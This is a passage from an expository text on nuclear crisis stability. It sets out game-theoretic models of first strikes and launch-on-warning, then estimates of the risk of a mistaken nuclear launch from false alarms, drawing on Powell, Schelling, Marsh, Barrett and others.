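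A single crisis may include both situations. While governments are moving troops or issuing demands, each can still step back, and the enormous damage a war would do encourages them to. If one comes to believe the other is about to fire at its silos, stepping back no longer keeps it out of the war, and it faces the choice in Schelling's game. Coupled alerts can move a crisis from the first situation to the second without any government deciding to escalate. Missile defences might have a similar effect. Baliga and Sjöström think a powerful defence could make war so much less damaging that fear would encourage attack instead of caution.

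In the model, the governments can take as long as they need to make a demand and reply to it, and neither mistakes a flock of birds or a test tape for an invasion.

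## When a first-strike advantage does not lead to war

A crisis can stay peaceful even if going first would be much better than going second, because a government that can still step back has an alternative to striking or waiting to be struck. Strategists had often argued that once war seems likely enough, a first strike may look like the least bad choice, even to a leader who knows how terrible the retaliation will be. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) identified four general conditions that together prevent this in games where both sides have a first-strike advantage. In every game that meets them, the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero, as he explained in the book chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (1990). He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

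### Why the chance to back down matters

A game much simpler than Powell's shows how a crisis can stay peaceful. Two countries are contesting a territory and take turns. On each turn, a country can strike, back down or hold on, but it cannot hold on in the final turn. If a country backs down, the crisis ends, and that country loses 20 while the other gains 10. In a nuclear war, the country that strikes first loses 60 and the country it attacks loses 100, as in the earlier two-country game.

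The country with the final turn backs down, because losing 20 is better than losing 60. Its opponent can predict this a turn earlier, and so holds on and gains the 10. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so neither country ever strikes. Striking first is still better by 40 than striking second, but that matters only to a country that expects an attack, and neither has reason to expect one.

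A leader may not trust this reasoning. Suppose the leader thinks the opponent might strike on its next turn, and that otherwise the crisis will end without loss.

| Chance that the opponent strikes next | Hold on | Back down | Strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | −20 | −60 | Hold on |
| 50% | −50 | −20 | −60 | Back down |
| 90% | −90 | −20 | −60 | Back down |

If the leader could not back down, they would strike once they thought the opponent was more than 60% likely to strike. The threshold in the earlier game was 75%, because both countries might fire at the same moment. When backing down is possible, the leader stands firm if they think the chance of an opposing strike is 20% or less, backs down if they think it is higher, and never strikes. If both leaders reason this way, each knows that a frightened opponent will back down rather than strike.

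The small game works only under assumptions that a real crisis may not meet. These assumptions are specific to this example and are not Powell's four conditions. One is that backing down is less bad than nuclear war. That is easy to accept in a dispute over territory, but a leader who expects defeat to end the regime may disagree.

Another assumption is that a concession stops the attack. This fails in a false alarm, because a leader who believes that missiles are already in the air cannot expect to stop them by giving up territory. The leader can only launch or ride out the attack.

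A short deadline does similar damage, even before anyone has fired. Suppose a leader is sure that the opponent is about to strike, and thinks there is a chance r that a concession will arrive too late or that the opponent will not believe it. The expected result of conceding is

−20 × (1 − r) − 100r = −20 − 80r

which is worse than the −60 from striking once r is above 50%. Over several days of negotiation, a leader could reasonably put r near zero. With seven minutes left, 50% is not a pessimistic figure.

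Accidental launches weaken the argument less than one might expect. If the opponent has a 1% chance of firing by mistake on each turn, holding on adds about 1 to a country's expected loss per turn. This makes both countries more willing to give way, but it doesn't make a first strike attractive, as long as ending the crisis also ends most of the danger.

Powell also allowed for more than two nuclear superpowers. With M of them, a crisis is still completely stable if a first strike is worthwhile only when the probability of war exceeds (M − 1)/M, which is 67% for three powers and 75% for four. Roughly, if war were certain, at least one power would have a chance of 1/M or more of starting it. The chance that another power would start it is then at most (M − 1)/M, which is too low to justify a strike by that power. A threshold of 75%, as in the earlier two-country game, would therefore be enough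 for three powers but not quite for four. Four powers might still avoid war at that threshold, but this proof would not rule it out.

### When the answer switches

In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two enlarged versions of a then-recent escalation model, covering both conventional and nuclear war. They found that the solution could change from nonpreemption to preemption depending on how they built the game and valued the outcomes.

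The small game has a threshold of this kind. If better weapons reduced the loss from striking first to 21, nothing would change, because backing down, with a loss of 20, would still be better. If they reduced it to 19, the country with the final turn would strike. Its opponent would therefore strike one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so war would begin on the first. No government could estimate such losses precisely enough to distinguish 19 from 21. This imprecision hardly matters for two countries with submarines at sea, because the loss from a nuclear war would far exceed the loss of a territory. It matters much more for a country whose weapons an opponent might hope to destroy.

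Some governments may want to move closer to the point at which they would strike first. In the Cold War the United States promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend its allies, but an opponent could doubt that an American president would start a nuclear war over another country's territory. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, modelled counterforce weapons as an answer to this doubt. In his account, they persuade a state's adversary that the probability of an attack as a last resort is greater than zero, without making the state confident enough to attack.

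Suppose counterforce weapons cut the loss from striking first to 30, and one president in ten would lose 40 by abandoning an ally. That president would strike rather than back down. The opponent cannot tell which kind of president it faces, so pressing its claim gives it a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100.

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

A one in ten chance is just enough to deter the challenge. If the opponent misjudges the odds or values the territory more than assumed, and challenges anyway, that is also the chance of nuclear war. Several writers had argued that counterforce strategies are necessarily irrational. Wagner concluded that they are not, which is a weaker claim than saying they are wise.

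Leaders can also make a threat believable without anyone ever preferring a nuclear strike to a concession. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance": a country takes steps that raise the risk of events slipping out of control, and the other side has to live with the same risk. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, measured a state's resolve by the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. In the small game, a country that gains 10 by prevailing, loses 20 by giving way and loses 100 in a war has a resolve of

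(10 + 20) / (10 + 100) = 27%

If giving way would mean a loss of 50 instead, the resolve is 55%. When both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute side backs down at the start, because otherwise it would run some risk and still have to back down later. Crises therefore occur only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one.

### An opponent who knows the policy

If a country announces that it will launch on warning, or its opponent infers this from its exercises, the opponent has to recalculate what an attack on the silos would achieve. In the illustration of a strike with 800 warheads on 400 silos, the attacker destroyed 359 missiles that were still in their silos. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the missiles will be launched before its warheads arrive, it can expect to destroy only 72, using about eleven warheads for each.

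The policy makes little difference in the version of the small game where a first strike costs 60. The opponent already prefers backing down by a wide margin, and raising the cost of a strike does not change a choice it was never going to make. With the more effective weapons, the policy can change the decision. A leader who would lose 30 by striking and 40 by giving way will strike, but if the other side has an 80% chance of launching in time, and a simultaneous exchange costs 70, the expected loss from striking is

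0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62

and giving way becomes the better choice. Launch on warning therefore protects a country mainly against an opponent who is close to preferring war, and against others it adds only the risk of war by error.

An opponent must also weigh the risk of a mistaken launch when deciding whether to hold out. It can reduce the danger by postponing missile tests or keeping submarines away from the coast, or it can give way earlier. This gives a launch-on-warning country some leverage in a crisis, but that country runs the risk as well and may be the less resolute side. Launch on warning makes each day of a crisis riskier for both sides, so the crisis is likely to be shorter, whether it ends in a concession or a mistaken launch.

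Powell found a similar effect for missile defence. He argued that American defences, unless they were extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of a nuclear weapon striking the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder. This would not require overconfidence, since a better-protected country can sensibly accept more risk.

### Deterrence when the signals are unreliable

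In the small game each side sees what the other has done. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018), who had cyberattacks in mind, analysed a defender who cannot be sure whether an attack has happened or who launched it. At most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then receives a signal, which may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom.

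The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party and loses 1 − y from retaliating against an innocent one, so it should retaliate if the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. This is the launch threshold from the decision between launching and waiting, with C = 1 − y and G = y.

Deterrence depends on how much attacking raises a country's chance of suffering retaliation. If the defender retaliates after 95% of attacks, but also strikes 5% of the time when the other country has not attacked, attacking raises that chance by only 90 percentage points. A country that may suffer retaliation whatever it does has less reason not to attack, so reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model.

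For missiles, false alarms hardly weaken deterrence. If a country rides out attacks and retaliates 70% of the time, attacking it raises the attacker's chance of punishment by 70 percentage points. If launching on warning raised the chance of retaliation to 95%, with a 1% chance of a launch on a false alarm, attacking would raise the chance of punishment by 94 points. The danger of launching on a false alarm is that it starts a war.

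Baliga and colleagues found that a defender that gets better at detecting attacks may be attacked more often. Suppose a defender retaliates only if it is at least 80% sure who attacked. Its alarm always points to country A, and out of ten alarms, nine are real attacks by A and one is false, so it retaliates. An improved system now also detects attacks by country B but cannot distinguish them from A's. If B's attacks are as common as A's, A is responsible for only nine alarms out of 19, or 47%. The defender no longer retaliates against A, so A has less to fear from attacking.

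Better identification alone can also backfire. If the defender gets a clear signal more often when a country attacks, an unclear signal becomes weaker evidence against that country, and the defender may respond to it less. Improving detection and identification together, so that attacks the defender used to miss now point plainly to the culprit, always reduces attacks. Aggression can also spread between otherwise unconnected attackers. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack with less risk of being blamed.

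Baliga and colleagues also asked how a defender should respond to signals of an attack if it can commit to its responses in advance. Commitment makes every attacker less likely to attack, as Schelling would have predicted. But the defender should not necessarily promise a harsher response to every signal. When attackers are more cautious, a larger share of the alarms are false or point to the wrong country, so the defender may do better to hold back after the more doubtful signals.

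The better a country's threat of retaliation deters attack, the less the country should believe its own alarms. Suppose, as in the earlier missile alarm example, that the odds of an attack being under way are 1 to 100 before the alarm, and that an alarm is 1,000 times likelier in a real attack. The alarm then makes an attack 91% probable. If a firm commitment to retaliate reduces the initial odds to 1 to 1,000, the same alarm makes an attack only 50% probable. This reasoning suggests that a nuclear power should commit very firmly to retaliating after nuclear explosions on its territory, and much less firmly to retaliating after a sensor report.

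How far the model applies to missiles is debatable. Satellites can usually detect where a silo missile was launched, so the results about hiding behind another attacker matter little for a large ICBM attack. They matter more for a missile from a submarine, or in a crisis that involves both Russia and China. In 1998 American investigators first attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where they found a room full of servers. The culprits were two 16-year-olds in California and an 18-year-old in Israel. The investigators had time to discover this, but a president responding to a missile warning would not.

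The defender in the model makes one decision after one signal, and cannot wait half an hour to find out whether anything explodes. The model also ends with retaliation, whereas a country hit by mistake with nuclear weapons would fire back. Its attackers strike only for gain, never out of fear, so the model can't show whether a known launch-on-warning policy would frighten an opponent into striking first. The result about commitment carries over best to real crises, because it follows from Bayes' rule and needs none of these assumptions.

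### Leaders who do not do the sums

The leaders in all of these models compare outcomes correctly. In the RAND report *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) replaced them with simulated leaders who reason as people under stress might. He began by writing short stories in which a national leader plausibly decides on a first strike, drawing on history, fiction, war games and talks with nuclear planners. He then searched research on human thinking for known errors that matched the stories, and organised the causes into a decision model whose rules a reader could inspect and change.

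Few of the routes to a first strike in Davis's model involved careful calculation. Most involved desperation or fatalism, along with what he called dangerous ideas: that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy is almost certain to go first, or that going second would be far worse than going first. These ideas describe the situation in which Schelling's players strike, but a leader may believe them when they are false.

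Davis listed several habits of thought that would help a leader to do so. People ignore low probabilities, or exaggerate the merits of a preferred option and the faults of the alternatives. They see an opponent as purely malevolent, and resist information that does not fit what they already think. In a crisis they may also decide by the worst case. In the small game, a leader who sees a 10% chance of attack should wait. A leader who considers only the worst case treats the attack as certain and, after also ceasing to think about concessions, compares only a loss of 100 with a loss of 60. Davis thought that such decision-makers might well choose differently if someone reminded them of their other aims.

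He thought launch under attack could contribute to this. A government's plans may depend on firing its ICBMs before they are destroyed, while its officers doubt that they will have enough warning and decision time to do it. He feared that in a crisis this doubt could turn the requirement to launch promptly into a perceived requirement to preempt. Harold Brown's argument for launch on warning is that even an unreliable option makes an attack less attractive to the opponent. But for a government that depends on the option, its unreliability is a reason to launch sooner.

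Davis also saw grounds for optimism, because political leaders are seldom awed by technical military calculations, many seek a range of advice, and they care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. He worried more about leaders delegating some of the decision to commanders, who might have poorer information and see their job as completing a mission.

As Davis acknowledged, nobody can test such a model against nuclear crises that ended in a first strike. He claimed only that it lays out lines of reasoning that a conventional calculation hides. That claim is modest and fair, although the stories he started from could only lead to conclusions that someone had already imagined.

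### Does nuclear instability prevent conventional war?

Although stability is valuable, some strategists have wanted less of it because of the stability–instability paradox, which Basil Liddell Hart stated in 1956 and which later became associated with Glenn Snyder. If both sides have secure second-strike capabilities, neither expects a conventional war to become nuclear, so both may feel safer starting one. During the Cold War, Americans who feared a Soviet invasion of Western Europe therefore looked for ways to link conventional war to nuclear war.

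*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) models two countries, either of which can begin a conventional war. If one does, both decide at the same time whether to launch a nuclear strike. A country that could destroy most of the other's weapons would be tempted to do so once fighting began. The weaker country knows this and would rather fire its weapons than lose them. Since both can foresee that a conventional war would turn nuclear, neither starts one.

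They then examined pairs of nuclear-armed countries between 1950 and 1992. They counted a pair as stable if each country could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland, and also tried measures that accounted for lopsided arsenals. Moving from an unstable to a stable position was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarised dispute, roughly a tenfold rise. The result held after they controlled for other influences.

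The size of this figure deserves limited weight because the whole period contains only 46 disputes among a handful of countries, and these include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The measure also doesn't account for launch on warning. It records whether each country could retaliate, so two countries with the same weapons count as equally stable whether they plan to fire on a radar report or wait for impact.

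Kroenig and Trager described cases in which the paradox fails. If a conventional war can escalate into a nuclear war by accident, greater instability may lead to more conventional wars. The stronger side holds back for fear of an accident, which makes fighting more attractive to the weaker side. Kroenig and Trager thought such cases were exceptions, but a launch-on-warning policy makes accidental escalation more likely.

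Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, built his model around accidents. A defender first chooses how strong its conventional forces will be, a challenger decides whether to make a challenge, and the defender then gives way or fights. A war ends in a conventional victory or a nuclear exchange, whichever comes first. If p is the defender's chance of winning conventionally, n is the rate at which accidents lead to nuclear war, and α sets the pace of conventional fighting, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

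n / (n + α / (p × (1 − p)))

Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. If n and α are equal, the chance of that is 20% when each side is equally likely to win and 8% when one side has a 90% chance of winning. Schram noted that n is higher when countries are accident-prone or have decentralised or automated launch decisions, so a launch-on-warning policy would probably raise it too.

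His results partly support the paradox, but they also show that more nuclear instability can cause deterrence to fail. Suppose the defender would lose 20 by giving up a territory that the challenger values at 10, each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and each is equally likely to win a conventional war. If a war has a 6% chance of turning nuclear, the defender's expected loss from fighting is about 15, so it would fight. The challenger would lose about 1 on average, so it does not attack. If the chance rises to 20%, the defender's expected loss from fighting is 28, so it would not fight. The challenger knows this and takes the territory.

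In Powell's later work on brinkmanship, a challenger can use more force only by running a greater risk of nuclear war. He found that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. According to Schram, the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan fits this pattern of restraint.

Even where instability deters a challenge, it does so only through the risk that the challenge adds. A warning system can malfunction when no one is challenging anyone, and an opponent who faces that danger whatever it does has no reason to be more careful. A country that wanted to discourage conventional attacks through nuclear risk would do better with a risk that appears only when fighting starts.

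Schram's model also explains some behaviour that looks reckless. Because the danger grows the longer a conflict lasts, a government may use more force to end it sooner. He suggests this is one reason the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively, since a slower and milder response would have left more time for the West to become involved.

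## The risk of a mistaken launch over a crisis or a year

Even if each false alarm has only a small chance of causing a mistaken launch, the risk adds up over a crisis or a year. Several researchers have tried to estimate the total by multiplying how often alarms occur, the chance that officers don't find the error before the deadline for launching, and the chance that the leader then launches.

### From one alarm to many

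Researchers usually treat alarms as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If mistaken launches occur at a rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−r × t)

where e is about 2.718, and

r = alarms per year × chance that an alarm is unresolved at the deadline × chance that the leader then launches

When the risk is small, doubling the length of a crisis almost doubles it.

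The chance that an alarm is unresolved falls as officers get more time to find the error. Analysts usually assume that resolution times are exponentially distributed, so most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer.

chance unresolved = e^(−time available / average time to resolve)

If alarms take three minutes on average to resolve, 1.8% of them outlast a 12-minute window and 13.5% outlast a 6-minute one. Halving the window therefore makes an alarm more than seven times as likely to outlast it.

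Officers have more time than the president to find the error, because they can look for it while others are locating and briefing the president. In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects a Russian ICBM at minute one and the president has to give the launch order by minute 17, which leaves 16 minutes. For a missile from a nearby submarine, Blair's figures leave four minutes.

The next table shows the risk in a month-long crisis with 12 alarms, about the American monthly average for 1977 to 1983, if a leader launches in response to one in 20 unresolved alarms. The one-in-20 rate is only an illustration.

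| Time to find the error | Alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one unresolved alarm in the month | Chance of a mistaken launch in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 0.5% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 12 minutes | 1.8% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 6 minutes | 13.5% | 80% | 8% |
| 4 minutes | 26% | 96% | 15% |

### Which alarms count

The main estimates all rely on conference counts that NORAD released for 1977 to 1983. Officers called missile display conferences to evaluate possible threats, and the number rose every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules on when to call a conference, and did not think the warning system was getting worse. She left out the nearly 18,000 routine conferences that officers also held in those seven years.

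Only six of the 999 possible threats led to a threat assessment conference, so an analyst who counts every possible threat as an alarm starts with a rate more than 160 times as high as one who counts only those six. The choice of what to count as an alarm affects the result more than anything in the mathematics.

### Estimates from the 1980s

Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott built an early computer simulation that used the higher count. Marsh objected that most of those conferences were not false alarms in NORAD's sense, and that the simulation made retaliation automatic whenever an alarm lasted too long, although a person always makes the decision.

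Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They modelled the sequence from alarm to launch and concluded that the new missiles with short flight times would leave almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack, unless a country adopted launch on warning. They thought both superpowers expected to have to adopt it in a serious crisis. They found that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

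The 50% figure requires only a small chance of failure per alarm. If a lengthy crisis lasts a month, the 1983 rate gives 21 alarms, and the chance that at least one stays unresolved reaches 50% if each has a 3.3% chance of outlasting the deadline. With an average resolution time of three minutes, that corresponds to a deadline of about ten minutes. But 50% is the chance of a severe alarm, not of a war. Estimating the risk of war also requires knowing how likely a leader is to launch and how often such crises happen.

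Sennott wrote separately about overlapping false alarms, which matter because two simultaneous errors can seem to confirm each other. With 255 alarms a year lasting three minutes on average, one alarm would begin during another about once every three years. The rate of overlap grows with the square of the alarm rate, so doubling the number of alarms would quadruple the overlaps.

Marsh's own calculation gives a very different answer, because she counted only the serious alarms. She put their rate at one a year, although six in seven years is one every 14 months. If a president were willing to launch on evidence from one kind of sensor, a false alarm could provide that evidence about once a year. She called this a lower bound on the time before a mistaken launch, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to convince the president.

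She then asked how long it would take for two false alarms to overlap, so that both kinds of sensor seemed to agree. Launching takes at least three minutes, so a second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first in a 30-minute attack. At one alarm a year, the chance of this is

27 / 525,600 = 0.005%

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The expected wait is about 19,500 years. For a submarine attack with a 12-minute flight, the second alarm would have to start within nine minutes, and the wait is 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it required both kinds of sensor to agree.

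The estimate of 19,500 years depends on the alarms being independent, and at least two of the six, the computer errors of November 1979 and June 1980, were poor examples of independent sensor errors. If only one serious alarm in a thousand came from a fault that made both kinds of sensor falsely report an attack, the wait would fall to about 950 years. At one in a hundred, the wait would be about a century. Marsh also assumed peacetime conditions. Her result is good evidence that requiring two sensors helps a great deal, but there is little reason to trust the number itself.

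In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) modeled how the choice of launch policy depends on the reliability of the whole American warning network, including its sensors, communication links and computers. They compared four policies, two of which were launching on impact and launching under attack.

### An estimate for a whole year

Estimating the risk over a year also requires knowing how often crises happen and whether a mistaken launch is possible in calm periods. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, combined these factors in a fault tree, a method engineers use to study failures in systems such as nuclear reactors. Analysts begin with the failure and work backwards to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, they multiply the probabilities, each conditional on the earlier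 events. If any one of several events is enough, they add the rates.

In this tree, a mistaken launch happens in a calm period only if a false alarm is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers escalate it to the conference that includes the president, and the president launches. Barrett and colleagues assumed that officers would accept weaker evidence in a crisis, so even a minor alarm still unresolved at the deadline could reach the president. They also included alarms from a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country.

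Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. They took the alarm rates from the 1977–83 data. They put the chance of a US–Russian crisis between zero and 6% a year, most likely 2%, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. They assumed that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days.

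According to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), alarms took an average of between one and six minutes to resolve. If an alarm in a crisis indicated ICBMs, the most likely time available was about 20 minutes for the United States and 16 for Russia. If it indicated submarine-launched missiles, the United States had about three minutes and Russia effectively none.

The study had almost no evidence about whether leaders would launch after a false alarm. For a crisis, it treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. For calm periods, it started from the same assumption but also had one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not launch. That case lowered the average to one in three.

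Because nobody knows whether a leader would believe an alarm in a calm period, they calculated the annual risk twice.

| Annual chance of a mistaken launch by either country | Launch possible in calm periods and crises | Launch possible only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range covering 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range in the middle column is very wide. Over 50 years, an annual risk of 0.02% means a 1% chance of at least one mistaken launch, while an annual risk of 7% means a 97% chance. Barrett and colleagues asked readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value.

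They checked the results against the historical record. The 37 years without a nuclear war between 1975 and 2012 are enough to reject an annual risk above 8% with 95% confidence, and the mean estimates are well below that. Extending the record to 2026 lowers the limit to about 6%. The test can reject only the highest estimates, since 51 years without a nuclear war are likely at any annual risk below about 1%.

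A different check gives a less plausible result. If mistaken launches happen only in crises, a mean risk of 1% a year and an average crisis frequency of 2.7% a year imply that more than a third of crises lead to a mistaken launch. This figure is rough because of rounding, but it is high for two governments that would both know a mistake could destroy them. The median results imply a lower risk, about one crisis in eight. Much of the implied risk comes from the assumption that leaders would launch half the time.

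Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes at on the order of 1% a year, without modelling warning systems. At that rate, there would be a 57% chance of a nuclear war within the 85-year life expectancy of a child born today.

He looks at how far past events went towards disaster, and compares this to the case of Concorde. The supersonic airliner had a perfect safety record until 2000, when a tyre burst, pieces of it ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire, causing a crash. Before then, Concorde tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Investigators could have seen the danger from these partial failures.

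Hellman estimated the risk of nuclear war by drawing on near misses, such as one in 1962 when a Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thought a 25% chance that the captain would have used it was not unreasonable. Near misses provide information about the risk that the absence of war does not, but the probability that each one would have gone further is a judgement, and another analyst could choose 2% as easily as 25%. Hellman's estimate of the risk from all causes is about the same as Barrett and colleagues' median for mistaken launches alone, but both figures are so rough that the agreement adds little confidence.

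### Moving submarines back

Barrett and colleagues used their model to compare two ways of reducing the risk. In the first, each country keeps its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs. Both countries' submarine missiles have the range for this. The number of false alarms stays the same, but officers have more time to resolve them. In the second, which Podvig proposed, a country secretly lowers the alert level of its forces for part of the time. Barrett and colleagues assumed that it would do so half the time and that no false alarm would cause a launch during those periods.

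| Median annual risk | No change | One country does it | Both do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines move back, launch possible in calm periods and crises | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Submarines move back, launch possible only in crises | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Half the time at lowered alert, launch possible in calm periods and crises | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Half the time at lowered alert, launch possible only in crises | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

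Lowering the alert level cuts the risk roughly in proportion to the time that forces spend at the lower level. Extra minutes to resolve an alarm have a larger effect because the share of unresolved alarms falls exponentially. If alarms take three minutes to resolve on average, extending the available time from four minutes to 16 reduces that share from 26% to 0.5%. Extra time helps most if launches are possible only in crises, in which case it reduces the median risk tenfold. In calm periods, most of the risk comes from alarms that are already serious, and in the model more time does not prevent these from reaching the president.

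A country that moves its submarines back gives its opponent extra time, which makes the opponent less likely to attack it by mistake. This works only if the opponent believes the submarines have moved, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that governments would need a way to verify it. They also warned that a country might exploit the other's belief that its submarines were far away and launch a surprise attack from close range.

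These comparisons are more dependable than the annual figures. If leaders are ten times less likely to launch than Barrett and colleagues assumed, every number in the table falls about tenfold, and moving submarines back is still the better measure. But the size of the benefit depends on how many alarms look like submarine attacks, and Barrett and colleagues had so little data on this that they let the share range from none to all.

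### Causes the annual figures leave out

*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 RAND paper by Barrett, presents fault trees for three routes to a nuclear war that neither government intended, but does not quantify them. The routes are a false alarm in an early-warning system, a conventional war near Russia that crosses a Russian nuclear threshold, and a false signal in Perimeter, the reserve Soviet command system.

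The tree for false alarms resembles the earlier one, but Barrett paid more attention to how several small problems could combine. In his example, Russia cannot afford to replace a failed satellite, so only one satellite can see the American missile fields. It detects flares, which might be launches, fires at oil and gas facilities or sunlight on clouds. Then a piece of space debris destroys it. Russian operators must decide whether the flares were an attack and whether an enemy caused the loss of contact. When Barrett wrote, Russia had one working early-warning satellite in an elongated orbit and none in the high orbit from which a satellite can watch one region continuously.

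Some alarms would also pass a test that requires two kinds of sensor to agree. Barrett thought that if the United States fired a long-range missile with a conventional warhead near Russia, Russian leaders might suspect it carried a nuclear warhead meant to disable their communications with an electromagnetic pulse.

The reserve crew that runs Perimeter can launch only after a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with the leadership. Barrett listed a terrorist bomb and a meteor among the events that could look like a nuclear attack. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they fall evenly over the globe, one explodes within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 2,000 years, so this is very unlikely to happen during a crisis. Terrorism and cyberattacks are harder to dismiss because an attacker could choose the moment, which makes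 the chance of several failures together much higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

A complete estimate would have to include many more routes. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, lists 14 interrelated scenarios, which differ in whether a conventional war comes first, whether escalation is deliberate and what kind of false alarm occurs. Adding up published estimates would count some risks twice, because some routes overlap, and would miss others.

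### How much the estimates can bear

Barrett and colleagues found that four inputs contributed most to the spread of their results: the time available before the deadline, the number of serious alarms a year, the proportion of alarms that look like ICBMs rather than submarine missiles, and the chance that leaders launch. Terrorism contributed little because other false alarms that reach leaders were at least ten times as frequent in the model.

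The alarm data are more than 40 years old. NORAD has chosen not to release figures since the mid-1980s, and computers, sensors and procedures have all changed. Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* describes alarms as still fairly routine, citing one at Ramstein Air Base in Germany that a Russian missile exercise set off, but says it is difficult to know how often they happen. Barrett and colleagues found that cutting the alarm rate in their model lowers the risk less than one might expect, because they estimated the chance that officers escalate an alarm from the number of past alarms that officers did not escalate. Fewer past alarms therefore gave weaker evidence that this chance is low.

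Podvig doubts that Russian leaders conferred about the Norwegian rocket at all. If he is right, there is no case of a leader who considered an alarm and declined to launch, and the same method would raise the average chance of a launch in a calm period from one in three to one in two. This result is odd, because learning that an alarm was less serious than people thought should not raise the estimated danger.

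Alarms are not independent, either. The faulty chip of 1980 caused two false alarms three days apart. If serious alarms were independent and averaged one a year, a second would follow within three days less than 1% of the time. Clustering may not change the average number of alarms, but it means that most crises would have fewer alarms than the models predict and a few would have many more. In calm periods a cluster is probably harmless, because officers who have just traced a fault will suspect it again. Marsh made a similar point about a second alarm that follows one known to be false.

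Alarms may also be more common in a crisis than in peacetime. Forces on both sides move and exercise more. Blair reported that NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack, so an ordinary breakdown could count as an alarm. Barrett and colleagues used unresolved alarms as a proxy for such breakdowns but kept the alarm rate at its peacetime level.

They also assumed that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet officers would normally have waited for nuclear explosions, and if Russian officers still would, an alarm alone could not lead to a Russian launch. That would leave only the risk of an American launch, which is at most half of the estimated total because the model gives both countries the same alarm rates and gives Russia less time.

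None of the models includes China, whose new early-warning system would add its own false alarms. The American data also cannot be applied to newer nuclear powers. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced that a missile was on its way. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) considers how the same mistake might unfold in North Korea, where the warning system relies on radar and has fewer backups, officers might fear admitting an error, and leaders had recently heard threats from the American president.

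The National Academies review concluded that there is little direct evidence for calculating the probability of nuclear war, and it did not replace the older estimates with a new one. It also concluded that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to decision-makers than an absolute figure. That favours the submarine result over the annual percentages.

The American government does not appear to have a better estimate. A follow-up study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), drew on seven months of classified briefings and found few attempts to assess the overall risk. Strategic Command has a tool for judging how likely deterrence is to fail against each nuclear-armed adversary. Analysts update it daily, and the commander sends a weekly summary to the defence secretary. But the tool is qualitative, and its official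 scope excludes inadvertent or accidental launches. A government could therefore change its launch policy without formally estimating how that would affect the risk of a mistaken launch.

The chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm has the least evidence behind it. An average of 50% in a crisis seems too high for a country with submarines at sea, since a leader who accepted the launch thresholds calculated earlier would almost always wait. If the true figure is 5%, the estimates for crises fall about tenfold. But those thresholds describe what a careful leader should do, and a frightened one might act differently. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out most of the research on how people make such decisions.

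## Experiments on nuclear decisions under a deadline

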